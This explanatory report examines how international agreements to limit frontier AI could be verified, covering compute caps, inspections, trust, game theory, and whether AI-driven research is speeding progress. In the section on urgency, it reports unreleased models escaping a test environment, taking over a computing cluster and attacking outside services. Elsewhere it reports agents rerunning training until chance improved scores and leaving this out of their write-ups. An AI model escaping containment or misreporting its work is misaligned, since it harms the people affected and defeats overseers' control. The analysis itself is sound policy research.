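# Trust and verification in international agreements to limit AI

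## What would an AI treaty limit, and what does it mean to design one without trust?

In an international agreement to limit artificial intelligence (AI), states or AI companies would promise each other to hold back the development of the most capable systems. No such treaty is in force, but researchers have drafted several, and pressure for one has grown. According to a 2026 report by IFP, a Washington think tank, over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government in July 2026 to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through coordination with other countries. People who want an agreement disagree about what could make it hold. Some would rely on the parties' good faith and their shared fear of an accident. Others assume that every party would cheat if it stood to gain, and want inspectors and tamper-proof hardware from the start.

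### How developers build a frontier model

A frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time, begins as a huge collection of random numbers. During a training run, thousands of specialised chips feed it text and other data, compare its output with the output it should have produced, and slightly adjust the numbers, repeating this for weeks or months. The chips mostly sit together in data centres because they have to exchange results constantly. When the run ends, the developer has a file it can copy and use. Using the finished model is called inference.

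Compute is the amount of computation used in training or inference, measured in arithmetic operations. One treaty draft would forbid training runs above 10^24 operations. A chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, roughly the practical speed of a good data-centre chip from 2023, would take about 80 years to reach that limit. A thousand such chips would take 29 days, and ten thousand would take three.

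AI developers need data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms are information, which an engineer can carry across a border on a drive, but compute depends on hardware. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) therefore argues that states can place checkable controls on chips more easily than on the other two inputs. The largest models at the time took tens of thousands of cutting-edge chips and hundreds of millions of dollars to create, which leaves traces in spending, electricity use and floor space. Very few firms can make the chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three firms produce the fast memory those chips need, and ASML alone builds the most advanced lithography machines. It also estimates that satellites can reliably detect data centres above about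 10 megawatts, enough power for some 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

Satellites can miss a site with a thousand chips, a tenth of the number they reliably find, and by the arithmetic above such a site could break a 10^24 cap within a month. Satellite images also show only the building and its cooling plant, not what the chips inside are doing. Gan (2026) explains in *Agreements Have a Clock* that a lab uses the same chips to serve customers, train stronger models and do safety research. A busy data centre is therefore not evidence of a forbidden training run. Harack and colleagues conclude that watching from outside is of limited use for rules about computations, so checking compliance with those rules requires the host's cooperation.

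### Four kinds of limit

Most proposals combine some of the following:

- Advance warning: each party tells the others before a large training run starts, say thirty days before any run above 10^25 operations.
- A cap: no training run may exceed a fixed size, such as the 10^24 operations in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).
- Licensing: a developer needs official permission before it trains or releases certain models, much as a drug company does before it sells a drug.
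- A pause: frontier development stops for a time, as in the AI Futures Project's "Plan A", in which the United States and China halt in 2035 at the level of top human experts and restart in 2040.

Requiring advance warning does not prohibit any activity. The thirty days are only an example. The requirement is modeled on the military practice of announcing exercises and troop movements. According to *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), this practice prevents needless alarm and gives the other parties time to prepare to observe.

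A cap is stricter, but it doesn't stop progress. Finke (2026) notes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that better data and algorithms would keep improving models under a fixed limit on training compute. A cap that looks tight today would therefore permit a more capable model next year, and parties who want to hold capability steady would have to keep lowering it. The 10^24 draft also sets a lower threshold, below which developers need neither approval nor monitoring.

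Licensing requires a developer to get official approval before a training run. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, four require an authority's approval before training and two would license developers or users. Governments could also do this domestically, without a treaty. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, outlined US legislation that would let the government block models it deems unsafe and might impose a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help to build its successor. Amodei still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. Common Dreams, in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would go further than a pause and permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI.

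Of the four, a pause on frontier training is the closest to a complete ban, but it is only partly as easy to verify. UNIDIR observes that a complete ban on a weapon is almost always easier to verify than a limit, because any example found is a violation, and that this encouraged the negotiators of the 1987 Intermediate-range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty to agree on zero missiles. Under a pause, the chips would stay legal and keep serving customers, so an inspector who found ten thousand of them running would not yet have found a violation.

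### Promises between companies and promises between states

Companies could act before governments do. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing* (2023), proposed that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and pause together when a model fails. Firms have some reason to want common rules, since a disaster at one could threaten the future of all the others. But Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, adds that such rules keep competition fair only if nobody can secretly break them to gain an advantage.

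National law governs promises between companies. A court can hold a firm to a contract and a regulator can fine it, but the law also restricts what competitors may agree on. Amodei wants AI companies in democracies to coordinate on safety standards and on the rate of progress. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he concedes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. The obstacle is presumably competition law, under which deals between rivals to hold back their products are suspect.

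States have no court of that kind above them. *Compliance and Enforcement in WMD-Related Treaties* (Dunworth, 2019) identifies the basic difference from domestic law as the lack of a supreme body with the authority to punish every breach. The UN Security Council can impose sanctions, but the United States and China can each veto them. Enforcing a treaty therefore depends on what the other parties are able and willing to do about a breach.

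States have satellites, intelligence services and the power to legislate, and a treaty between them would reach companies through legislation. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, requires each member to make the forbidden acts crimes at home. But a state can't solve the problem alone. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a state that regulates only its own developers may still face the same hazards from other countries' systems, and it has weakened its own industry.

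### From declaration to response

UNIDIR defines verification as gathering and analysing information to judge whether the parties are complying. Monitoring is the information-gathering part of verification. Enforcement is a separate, later step in which the other parties act against a violator.

Suppose two states agree on a cap. Each first declares where its large data centres are, how many chips of each type they hold, and what training runs it has planned. Monitoring then checks these declarations. States can do some of this without permission through national technical means, the usual term for satellites, signals intelligence and other ways of watching a country without its help. The rest requires the host's consent. Seven of the eight proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison include on-site inspectors, and several add attestation, a tamper-resistant record of what a chip has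 done, produced by hardware or cryptography.

Someone still has to judge what the evidence means. If a site declares 10,000 chips and the inspectors count 9,600, the missing 400 could be in a repair shop or a hidden cluster, or somebody may have miscounted. UNIDIR notes that some breaches come from honest disagreement about what a treaty's terms mean. Whoever judges the evidence has to distinguish such cases from cheating, and the parties then have to choose a response. Dunworth ranks the options from soft to hard, with technical or legal help at the soft end and public shaming, loss of privileges and sanctions further along.

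The handbook's test for a military treaty is whether the verification system has a reasonable chance of detecting a significant violation in time for the other parties to act. For AI, that deadline depends on breakout time, the time a violator needs to turn a breach into an advantage that others cannot undo. If breakout takes four months and inspectors need six to agree on what they saw, even an accurate finding will come too late.

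Detection is also weak if the parties cannot respond to a violation. Finke considers a case in which they cannot shut down one another's AI development, and finds that the main deterrent to a great power breaking its word would be the damage to its reputation. That might be enough for a state that expects to trade and negotiate with the others for decades, but it seems unlikely to deter one that sees a chance at a decisive lead.

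### From good faith to adversarial design

How strict each step has to be depends on what the designers assume about the parties. A good-faith design assumes that they mean to comply and that breaches are mostly mistakes, so it relies on reports, consultations and help for members who fall behind. An adversarial design has to work even if each party would cheat whenever it benefited from doing so. It therefore needs surprise inspections, evidence that the inspected party cannot fake, and a response prepared in advance. These are two ends of a scale, and an agreement can sit at different points on it for different steps. For example, it could combine strict monitoring with a mild response.

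To describe an adversarial party, Harack and colleagues borrow the term "covert adversary" from cryptography. It means a party that follows the verification procedure only to the extent that violations might be detected. A fair chance of detection restrains such a party, and UNIDIR accordingly holds that verification can deter even when it is far from perfect. Verification does little to deter a government that doesn't mind getting caught, so the other parties have to spot its preparations early and maintain their own defences.

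A conditional cooperator, a party that complies if the others do, falls between the two ends. Many governments plausibly belong here; Harack and colleagues write that states often won't bind themselves unless their counterparts are similarly bound. An agreement between two conditional cooperators can still collapse even though neither wants to break it. Suppose each hears a rumour that the other has a secret data centre, and neither can check. Both go back to racing. Inspections would have prevented this, even with no violations to find, by letting each side show that it was complying.

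An adversarial design protects honest parties too, but it also burdens them with checks. The International Atomic Energy Agency spends enormous resources checking the civilian nuclear facilities of every non-nuclear member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, although only a tiny minority might cheat, because it bases its checks on what states could do rather than what they intend. UNIDIR warns that parties that regard each other as enemies tend to want thorough checks on the other side and very few on themselves, and may read even an accidental violation as a threat. A good-faith design avoids most of that expense and friction, but it offers little protection if one important party turns out to be acting in bad faith. Most of the technical literature on AI agreements leans adversarial for this reason. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart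 (2024) plan for well-resourced states that actively try to subvert the checks, and consider strong verification crucial whether the motto is "trust but verify" or "distrust and verify".

### Interest, consent and trust

People who argue about whether rivals "trust each other enough" for a treaty often confuse three things. A shared interest in restraint means that each party would rather have everyone hold back than have no one do so. Consent to inspection means that a party lets others look. Trust here means expecting the other side to comply even if nobody could check.

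The first of these doesn't require friendship. Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin based their 1961 theory of arms control on the idea that relations with potential enemies contain "strong elements of mutual interest", above all in avoiding a war that neither side wants. Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009) calls their definition of arms control the most widely used.

Governments may want a treaty's limits without consenting to inspection. According to the encyclopedia entry *Arms Control*, for much of the Cold War the United States wanted inspection first and disarmament later, while the Soviet Union wanted disarmament first and inspection "later, if ever". Both governments said they wanted limits, but the Soviet Union was more secretive and had more to lose from inspections. Sometimes a treaty doesn't need inspections. Harack and colleagues note that the naval agreements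 of the early twentieth century did without them because governments thought it infeasible to hide a naval build-up. AI training runs are much easier to hide than battleships.

The INF Treaty shows that countries can have an interest in an agreement and consent to its verification with very little trust. According to *Verification, Compliance and Enforcement* (2015), the two superpowers accepted intrusive on-site inspections that had previously been inconceivable. The treaty stationed inspectors permanently at missile production facilities and let them x-ray missile canisters to identify the type inside, at a resolution too low to reveal the design. Countries that trusted each other would not need such measures. The United States and China could in principle admit each other's inspectors because both feared losing control of an AI system, even if each was convinced that the other would cheat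 as soon as inspections ended. Similarly, in Gan's model of a pause, both countries gain from mutual restraint but keep an incentive to advance in secret.

*The Closing Window* (2026) objects that major powers need a minimum of trust before they can even agree to verify each other. This seems right, but only for a limited kind of trust. A government that opens its data centres has to believe that the inspectors aren't there only to spy and that the other side won't withdraw once it has seen what it wanted to see. It can believe both and still expect the other side to cheat wherever nobody is checking. UNIDIR finds that successful verification may also increase trust between the parties more generally. *The Closing Window* suggests that the United States and China begin by telling each other where their major AI data centres are. This needs hardly any trust, because each side can check the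 other's list against its own satellite images.

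## Why is AI that improves AI said to make limits urgent?

Many people who call for limits on AI think there is little time to build an agreement slowly, by exchanging lists of data centres and checking them against satellite images, because AI systems have begun to do part of the work of building their successors. This process, called recursive self-improvement, could make AI progress faster and faster. A treaty that took five years to negotiate might then come into force after developers had already built what it forbids.

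### From Good's machine to a software explosion

The core idea dates from 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good argued in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, because design is an intellectual task. The machines it designed would be better designers still, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". His argument doesn't establish how fast this would happen, since each improvement might be harder to find than the last.

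Newer models are meant to fill that gap, and they don't require a machine as broadly capable as Good's. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought asked what would happen if AI took over AI research and development (R&D) while the supply of chips stayed fixed. All further gains would then have to come from software, meaning better algorithms, training methods and data. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot study by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reports that some economic models predict automated research could compress many years of progress at the current rate into months.

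The argument for urgency runs roughly as follows:

1. AI systems will soon do most or all of the work of AI research.
2. More research effort produces better AI software, even on the same chips.
3. Better software adds research effort, because the same chips can then run more AI researchers, or cleverer ones.
4. New improvements don't become harder to find so quickly that they cancel out this extra effort.
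5. No other input, such as chips or time for experiments, stops the process early.
6. Safety research, regulation and diplomacy don't speed up to match.

Sceptics mostly attack the premises about diminishing returns and other inputs. The last premise gets less attention, but the argument depends on it, because if safety work and diplomacy sped up as much as everything else, the same events would just happen sooner.

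### The simple model

In the model, A is the level of AI software, measured for example by how much useful work a fixed set of chips can do, and R is the total research effort that people and machines have put into software so far. The model assumes that A = cR^r, where c is a constant, so each doubling of R doubles A r times. It also assumes that AI supplies all new research effort, in proportion to A, so dR/dt = kA, where k is another constant.

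To double A, researchers have to multiply R by 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the one before. Meanwhile the AI doing the research has become twice as productive. Dividing the extra effort by the extra productivity gives the factor by which the time per doubling changes:

2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

With r = 1.2, the next doubling needs 1.78 times the effort, and AI that is twice as productive supplies it in 0.89 of the time. Progress speeds up. With r = 0.8, the next doubling needs 2.38 times the effort and takes 1.19 times as long, so progress slows down even though machines do all the research. If the first doubling takes six months (an arbitrary starting point), the difference builds up like this:

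| r | Change in time per doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | × 1.19 | 28.5 months | 12.3 years |
| 1.0 | × 1 | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | × 0.89 | 2.1 months | 3.1 years |

Ten doublings is roughly a thousandfold improvement. With r = 1.2, the intervals shrink so quickly that their sum is finite, and the formula produces infinitely many doublings within 55 months. No real process can do that, so some limit that the model leaves out must slow the doublings first.

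So a lot depends on whether r is above or below 1, and nobody has measured it well. Researchers estimate it by comparing past improvements in a field's software with the effort that went into them. Suppose efficiency doubled three times while cumulative effort grew 5.7-fold, which is 2.5 doublings. Then r is 1.2. If effort actually grew 13.5-fold, r is 0.8, and records of past research effort are poor enough to allow an error of that size. Davidson and Tom Houlden, in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), took 1.2 as their middle estimate and allowed for anything from 0.4 to 3.6. Past researchers also usually had more computing power to experiment with each year, so some of the progress that these estimates credit to effort may have come from hardware.

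### How much of the research AI already does

Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The company used its own models to rate the work, which makes the exact share hard to interpret, but a constant bias in the ratings wouldn't produce such a steep rise. Claude's judgment seems to be improving too. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment in which Claude chose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. It matched the human researcher's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

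Extrapolations from such trends differ by years. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates from Anthropic's data to nearly full automation by the end of 2027. IFP reports that leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have spoken of 2028, while a simple METR forecast has AI doing over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032.

AI has done much worse in tests of whole research projects. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. Each model got 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, or 35% on a generous reading that ignores how much its technique slowed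 training. The technique from Anthropic's Fable 5 did not improve performance. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups mostly left this out. Newer models that had probably read the human paper during training still fell short of its result, so carrying out a known idea is also a bottleneck.

AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports a similar failure. Its researchers gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished papers, six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The papers' authors reviewed the results and rejected both. The agents had dropped promising ideas because of poor data and stopped with more than half of one budget unspent. The reviewers knew that a machine had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, but neither explains why the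 agents ignored explicit instructions.

These failures are evidence against full automation in late 2026. They are weaker evidence against a speed-up, because both experiments left the agents to work alone. Researchers inside the companies mostly use AI as an assistant and correct it as they go, so a model that can't finish a project can still save them a great deal of time.

### Has progress sped up?

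The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic gave METR access to internal data for 11 weeks, including benchmark scores for unreleased models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the scores had grown about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though with a lot of uncertainty. On a simple reading, Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help.

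METR itself gives a wider range for the true speed-up, from 1.3 to 3 times. According to Infobae, this is because the index measures tasks whose answers are easy to check, where AI improves fastest, and because progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow.

AI progress can also accelerate for reasons other than AI doing research. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, improved two to three times as fast as other models on several measures. The likely explanations are that models use more computing power when answering and that developers rely more on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Human researchers could have made both changes. The most important part of METR's finding for this argument is therefore its attribution of the acceleration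 to AI, which outsiders can't check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

Public benchmarks do not settle whether AI progress has sped up recently. IFP notes that Epoch AI's own tests showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. Mowshowitz replies that one could conclude this from the public models alone, but that the unreleased ones rule it out.

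Google DeepMind, by contrast, found no significant speed-up in its own AI research from start to finish. *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT, summarises the company's October report on its Gemini 4 Argon model. AI wrote over 75% of the production code, but agents handled only 11.9% of code changes entirely on their own, up from 7.5% in April. An index built from 92 tests had risen by 0.118 points a month since April, compared with 0.091 before, but this 30% increase in pace was not statistically significant. Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to investment and computing power. The report also relied on a survey of 12 senior staff, a small sample.

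Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026) reports that by the end of November the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was crediting advances in recursive self-improvement for faster model development and better performance. He may have been describing newer models, or using the term loosely. Some people reserve "recursive self-improvement" for an AI that designs its successor without human help, and Mathur's *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (2026) reports that Google intends to keep humans in charge of the process. In the broader sense of AI doing a growing share of the work, recursive self-improvement is under way at both Anthropic and Google. There is good evidence of a substantial speed-up at Anthropic, but the only evidence of one at Google is an executive's statement.

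### What the extra time would be for

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons to fear fast AI progress. The first is that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it is increasingly able to build the next generation of AI, and it could advance faster than people can learn to understand and control it. The second is an incident in July, when several unreleased OpenAI models worked together to break out of a closed test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including the AI platform Hugging Face. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months an equally disobedient but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

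Fast progress and unreliable obedience each make the other more dangerous. If progress were slow, engineers could treat the July incident as a fault and spend years fixing it. Fast progress would be much less frightening if AI were reliably obedient. Amodei thinks even an extra year or two spent making models safe could greatly reduce the danger. He considers the 2023 calls for a pause mistaken because models were then too weak to deceive or scheme, so researchers had little to study. Under his plan, outside evaluators would confirm that each company spends enough time on safety.

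AI might speed up safety research too, in which case the gap that Amodei fears might never open. An experiment that IFP describes offers some evidence for this. Anthropic's models improved performance on an open problem in AI safety by 97%, while two human researchers with a similar amount of time improved it by 23%. But *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) points out that existing data may not show whether automation accelerates capabilities more than safety. Even if it accelerated both equally, governments would fall behind, because legislators and treaty negotiators can't be copied to do more work, as AI models can.

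"Pacing the Frontier", a July 2026 letter from AI company employees, is based on similar worries but asks only for the tools that would make a slowdown possible. The Institute for Progress (IFP) identifies three claims behind the letter: that the companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would pose serious risks, and that the ability to slow down is a good response. The letter gives no specific justification for any of them.

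IFP's own review finds empirical support for rapid progress towards full automation. It is less well understood how much acceleration would follow and how dangerous that would be, and the arguments on both points are more qualitative. IFP takes seriously the possibility that full automation would only keep progress going at its current pace. In the simple model, this is the case of r = 1, where machines do more and more work to find improvements at a constant rate. IFP also describes how acceleration could do harm. New capabilities could help attackers before anyone had built a defence, companies could lose control of their models, and one company could gain enormous power from systems that nobody else had.

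It recommends that the government and companies agree in advance on thresholds for dangerous kinds of automated research. If a company crossed one, incentives would encourage it to shift chips and staff to safety work or to putting existing AI to use. Capabilities might still improve much faster than they do today. This is a sensible approach to a risk of unknown size, provided someone can tell when a company has crossed a threshold.

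### Chips, experiments and motives

The most serious technical objection is that research depends on chips and time as well as researchers. An AI with a brilliant idea for a training method still has to test it on chips, and some experiments take weeks however clever the experimenter is. Software improvements get more out of the same chips, but probably not enough to remove the constraint.

In this model, a fairly mild bottleneck is enough to turn an explosion into a slowdown. Suppose that research effort grows as A^s instead of in proportion to A, with s below 1 because experiments slow the work. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/r − s) times as long as the one before, so progress speeds up only if r times s is greater than 1. With r = 1.2, s has to exceed 0.83. At s = 0.75, each doubling takes 1.06 times as long as the one before.

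Anthropic's figures give a rough but unreliable estimate of s. In informal polls, staff who used the strongest internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, while the company's progress only about doubled. If both numbers were right and all of the doubling came from AI, s would be about 0.28 and the bottleneck would be severe. But METR considers the polls very weak evidence. If staff were 2.3 times as productive instead, the same doubling would put s at 0.83, right on the boundary.

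Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that shortages of memory chips were limiting how fast AI could accelerate. *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* (Albergotti, 2026) reports him adding that this "may be a good thing". Nine months later, METR, which had much better access, saw no significant bottleneck at Anthropic in chips, experiments, data or algorithms for the next 12 months. It wasn't confident in that assessment, which had changed several times as it received more information. Compute therefore seems more likely to slow a later explosion in AI progress than to prevent a speed-up in 2027.

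The other common objection is about motives. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when METR's findings came out, and a company whose product improves itself is an attractive investment. Amodei acknowledges that warnings about AI risk have brought accusations of hype and of trying to steer regulation for the company's benefit. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* explains that METR accepts no payment from AI companies but depends on them for access and free use of their models.

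METR concluded, though, that the public August version of Anthropic's risk report understated the acceleration, which would be odd if the company were exaggerating. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Companies have reasons to sound impressive to investors and unalarming in safety documents. These motives may also explain why Google's co-founder Sergey Brin talked about Gemini helping to build the next Gemini in the same week that the company's safety report found no significant speed-up. Neither kind of statement should be taken at face value, and the remedy would be data that outsiders can examine.

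Anthropic's reason for withholding that data is a problem for any treaty. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which co-founder Sam McCandlish says that revealing what drives the speed-up would be commercially harmful and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. This is a version of the transparency-security trade-off, in which evidence that would prove a claim also gives away secrets. If a company won't show such evidence to the public, its government is unlikely to want to show it to a rival.

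### Less time to negotiate, more to gain from cheating

If AI does speed up AI development, negotiators have less time to agree on a useful limit. At twice the old pace, a three-year negotiation would span six years' worth of progress. A limit that looked cautious when talks opened could be useless by the time the parties signed, especially since a cap on training compute doesn't stop improvements in software. This is the best case for preparing inspections and hardware before anyone has agreed to a limit. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes a report in which Anthropic argues along these lines that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, in a form that others can verify.

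Cheating also becomes more rewarding. In the model with a first doubling of six months, if two countries agree to stop after five doublings and one secretly continues for a year, its software becomes 1.8 times as good as its rival's when r = 0.8, and about 19 times as good when r = 1.2. The smaller lead might bring a modest commercial advantage, while the larger one might be decisive, and neither government knows in advance which value of r applies.

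That uncertainty gives both countries a reason to want restraint, since each would be running a process it might not control. The process also shortens the breakout time, so inspectors have less time to catch a violation. If they took six months to agree that the violation was real, the cheater's software would by then be 1.4 times as good with r = 0.8, and 3.7 times as good with r = 1.2.

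## When does it pay a rival to keep an agreement?

A state considering cheating on an AI treaty has to weigh the value of a secret lead against what it would lose if the treaty collapsed. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has two simple models of this decision, the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. Of the two, only the stag hunt is a situation in which trust can hold an agreement together.

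### Two games

Suppose states A and B can each restrain their AI development or race. The tables give the value of each outcome on an arbitrary scale, first for A and then for B. This is a prisoner's dilemma:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

And this is a stag hunt:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
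| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

In these examples, the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt differ only in the payoff for racing while the other side holds back, which game theorists call T, for temptation. T is 5 in the prisoner's dilemma and 2 in the stag hunt. In both games, the payoff is R = 3 for mutual restraint, P = 1 for mutual racing, and S = 0 for restraining alone.

In the prisoner's dilemma, state A does better by racing whatever state B does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if B holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if B races. The same is true for B, so both race and get 1, although each would have got 3 if both had held back. The stag hunt is named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if everyone stays at his post, while any of them can leave to chase a rabbit. In this game, neither state wants to race if it expects the other to hold back. But mutual racing is also stable,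 because a state that holds back alone gets nothing.

Let p be the probability A assigns to B restraining. In the stag hunt, restraint is worth 3p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Restraint is better once p exceeds one half, so A needs only moderate confidence in B. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is worth 1 + 4p, which is always more than 3p, so A would do better by cheating even if it were certain that B would comply.

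Fear of being exploited can also prevent cooperation in a stag hunt. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, considers this fear the main reason states fail to cooperate. If A would lose its independence by restraining alone, say with a payoff of S = −5 instead of 0, then A needs to be 86% sure that B will also restrain before it makes sense for A to do so. States that can survive being cheated can wait and see what the other side does.

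Jervis's security dilemma makes such confidence hard to gain. Many of the things a state does to protect itself make other states less safe. Britain needed a strong navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could raid other countries' coasts. AI has this problem too, since a model that finds flaws in its owner's software can also find them in a rival's. Planners can also overlook the option of restraint. Jervis cites a 1903 British army memo on whether to build a railway towards the Persian-Afghan border. The memo covered what would happen if Britain built one, if Russia did, and if both did, but left out the possibility that neither would.

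### What reassurance can do

In a stag hunt, a state that wants restraint has to convince the other side that it does. Promises don't help much, because a state that planned to cheat would make the same ones. The cheater would even gain more from being believed. With the numbers above, its payoff would rise from 1 to 5, while an honest state's would rise only from 1 to 3. The other side therefore can't tell them apart by a gesture that is equally burdensome for both.

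Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, shows that costly signals can solve this problem if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. The signal has to be a step that a would-be cheater would be especially reluctant to take. Mikhail Gorbachev's withdrawals from Europe in the late 1980s, many of them unilateral, persuaded even suspicious Western observers because a leader who wanted to expand would have been giving up the means to do it. A rough equivalent for AI would be to move chips from secret sites to places the other side can watch. A state that never meant to use the chips secretly would lose little by moving them.

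Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested Kydd's model in laboratory experiments and found strong support for it, though a laboratory game is much simpler than a dispute between governments. Reassurance has also sometimes been the wrong policy. Jervis argues that Britain in the 1930s treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances, partly because it had learned from the First World War to avoid needless spirals of hostility. And a sincere government cannot bind its successors, so an honest signal today may be weak evidence of how the country will act over the next decade.

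Jervis suggests two measures for states that would each cooperate if they expected the other to. Inspections relieve immediate worries and warn of later trouble. Splitting one large bargain into a series of small ones limits what either side can lose at each step. In a prisoner's dilemma, each state would prefer to cheat even if the other complied, so inspections have to make cheating unprofitable as well as show that the other side is complying.

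### How much detection is enough

Complying can serve a state better than cheating if the two states expect to deal with each other for a long time. In a simple model, a payoff in the next period counts d times as much as the same payoff now, with d between 0 and 1. While both states comply, each gets R per period. A state that cheats gets T for one period, and the other side catches it with probability q. If it is caught, both race from then on and each gets P per period. Otherwise they carry on as before.

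The immediate gain from cheating is T − R. Being caught costs R − P in every later period, and the present value of that stream is d(R − P)/(1 − d). Compliance pays if the expected loss is at least as large as the gain:

q × d(R − P)/(1 − d) ≥ T − R

Solving for q gives the required chance of detection:

q ≥ (T − R)(1 − d) / (d(R − P))

With R = 3, P = 1 and d = 0.9, a party that gets caught loses 18. If T = 5, the gain from cheating is 2, so a detection chance of 2/18, or about 11%, is enough to deter it. If T = 20, the gain is 17 and the required chance is about 94%. Above T = 21, even certain detection doesn't deter cheating. With the same inspectors, the treaty could therefore be easy to keep at T = 5 and hopeless above T = 21.

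The result also depends on how patient the parties are and how long the punishment lasts:

| Assumptions | Detection needed, T = 5 | Detection needed, T = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| d = 0.9, racing forever after a breach | 11% | 94% |
| d = 0.8, racing forever after a breach | 25% | impossible |
| d = 0.9, racing for three periods, then restraint again | 41% | impossible |
| d = 0.9, and a 20% chance each period that the contest ends for good | 39% | impossible |

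Permanent punishment looks best in the table, but it is dangerous when inspectors make mistakes. If they have a 2% chance each month of wrongly accusing a complying state, an agreement that ends at the first accusation has a 70% chance of collapsing within five years. A shorter punishment lets the parties recover from a mistake, but they need much better detection to deter cheating.

The last row of the table roughly describes a problem that Abraham, Kavner and Moon studied for the research organisation RAND in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can replace human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. In ordinary repeated games, the threat of future punishment deters cheating. But AGI would arrive only once and might end the game, so a cheater who reached it first might never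 be punished. In their model, cooperation is easier to sustain when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, provided that the benefits of restraint are large in the meantime. If the model is right, an agreement is easier to keep while both governments believe AGI is still some way off, which is an argument for making one early.

Negotiators can also reduce T directly. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes comparing agreements by how much they would improve the first defector's chances of winning the race. It concludes that checks that make it hard to build a large lead would probably make an agreement more stable. In the example above, cutting T from 20 to 5 lowers the required detection chance from 94% to 11%. Cutting T is likely to be easier than finding inspectors who catch nearly everything.

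### Secret projects and breakout

The formula assumes that an undetected breach leaves the situation as it was. This is reasonable for a slightly oversized training run, but not for a project that gives the cheater a lasting lead. Inspectors have to find such a project before it finishes.

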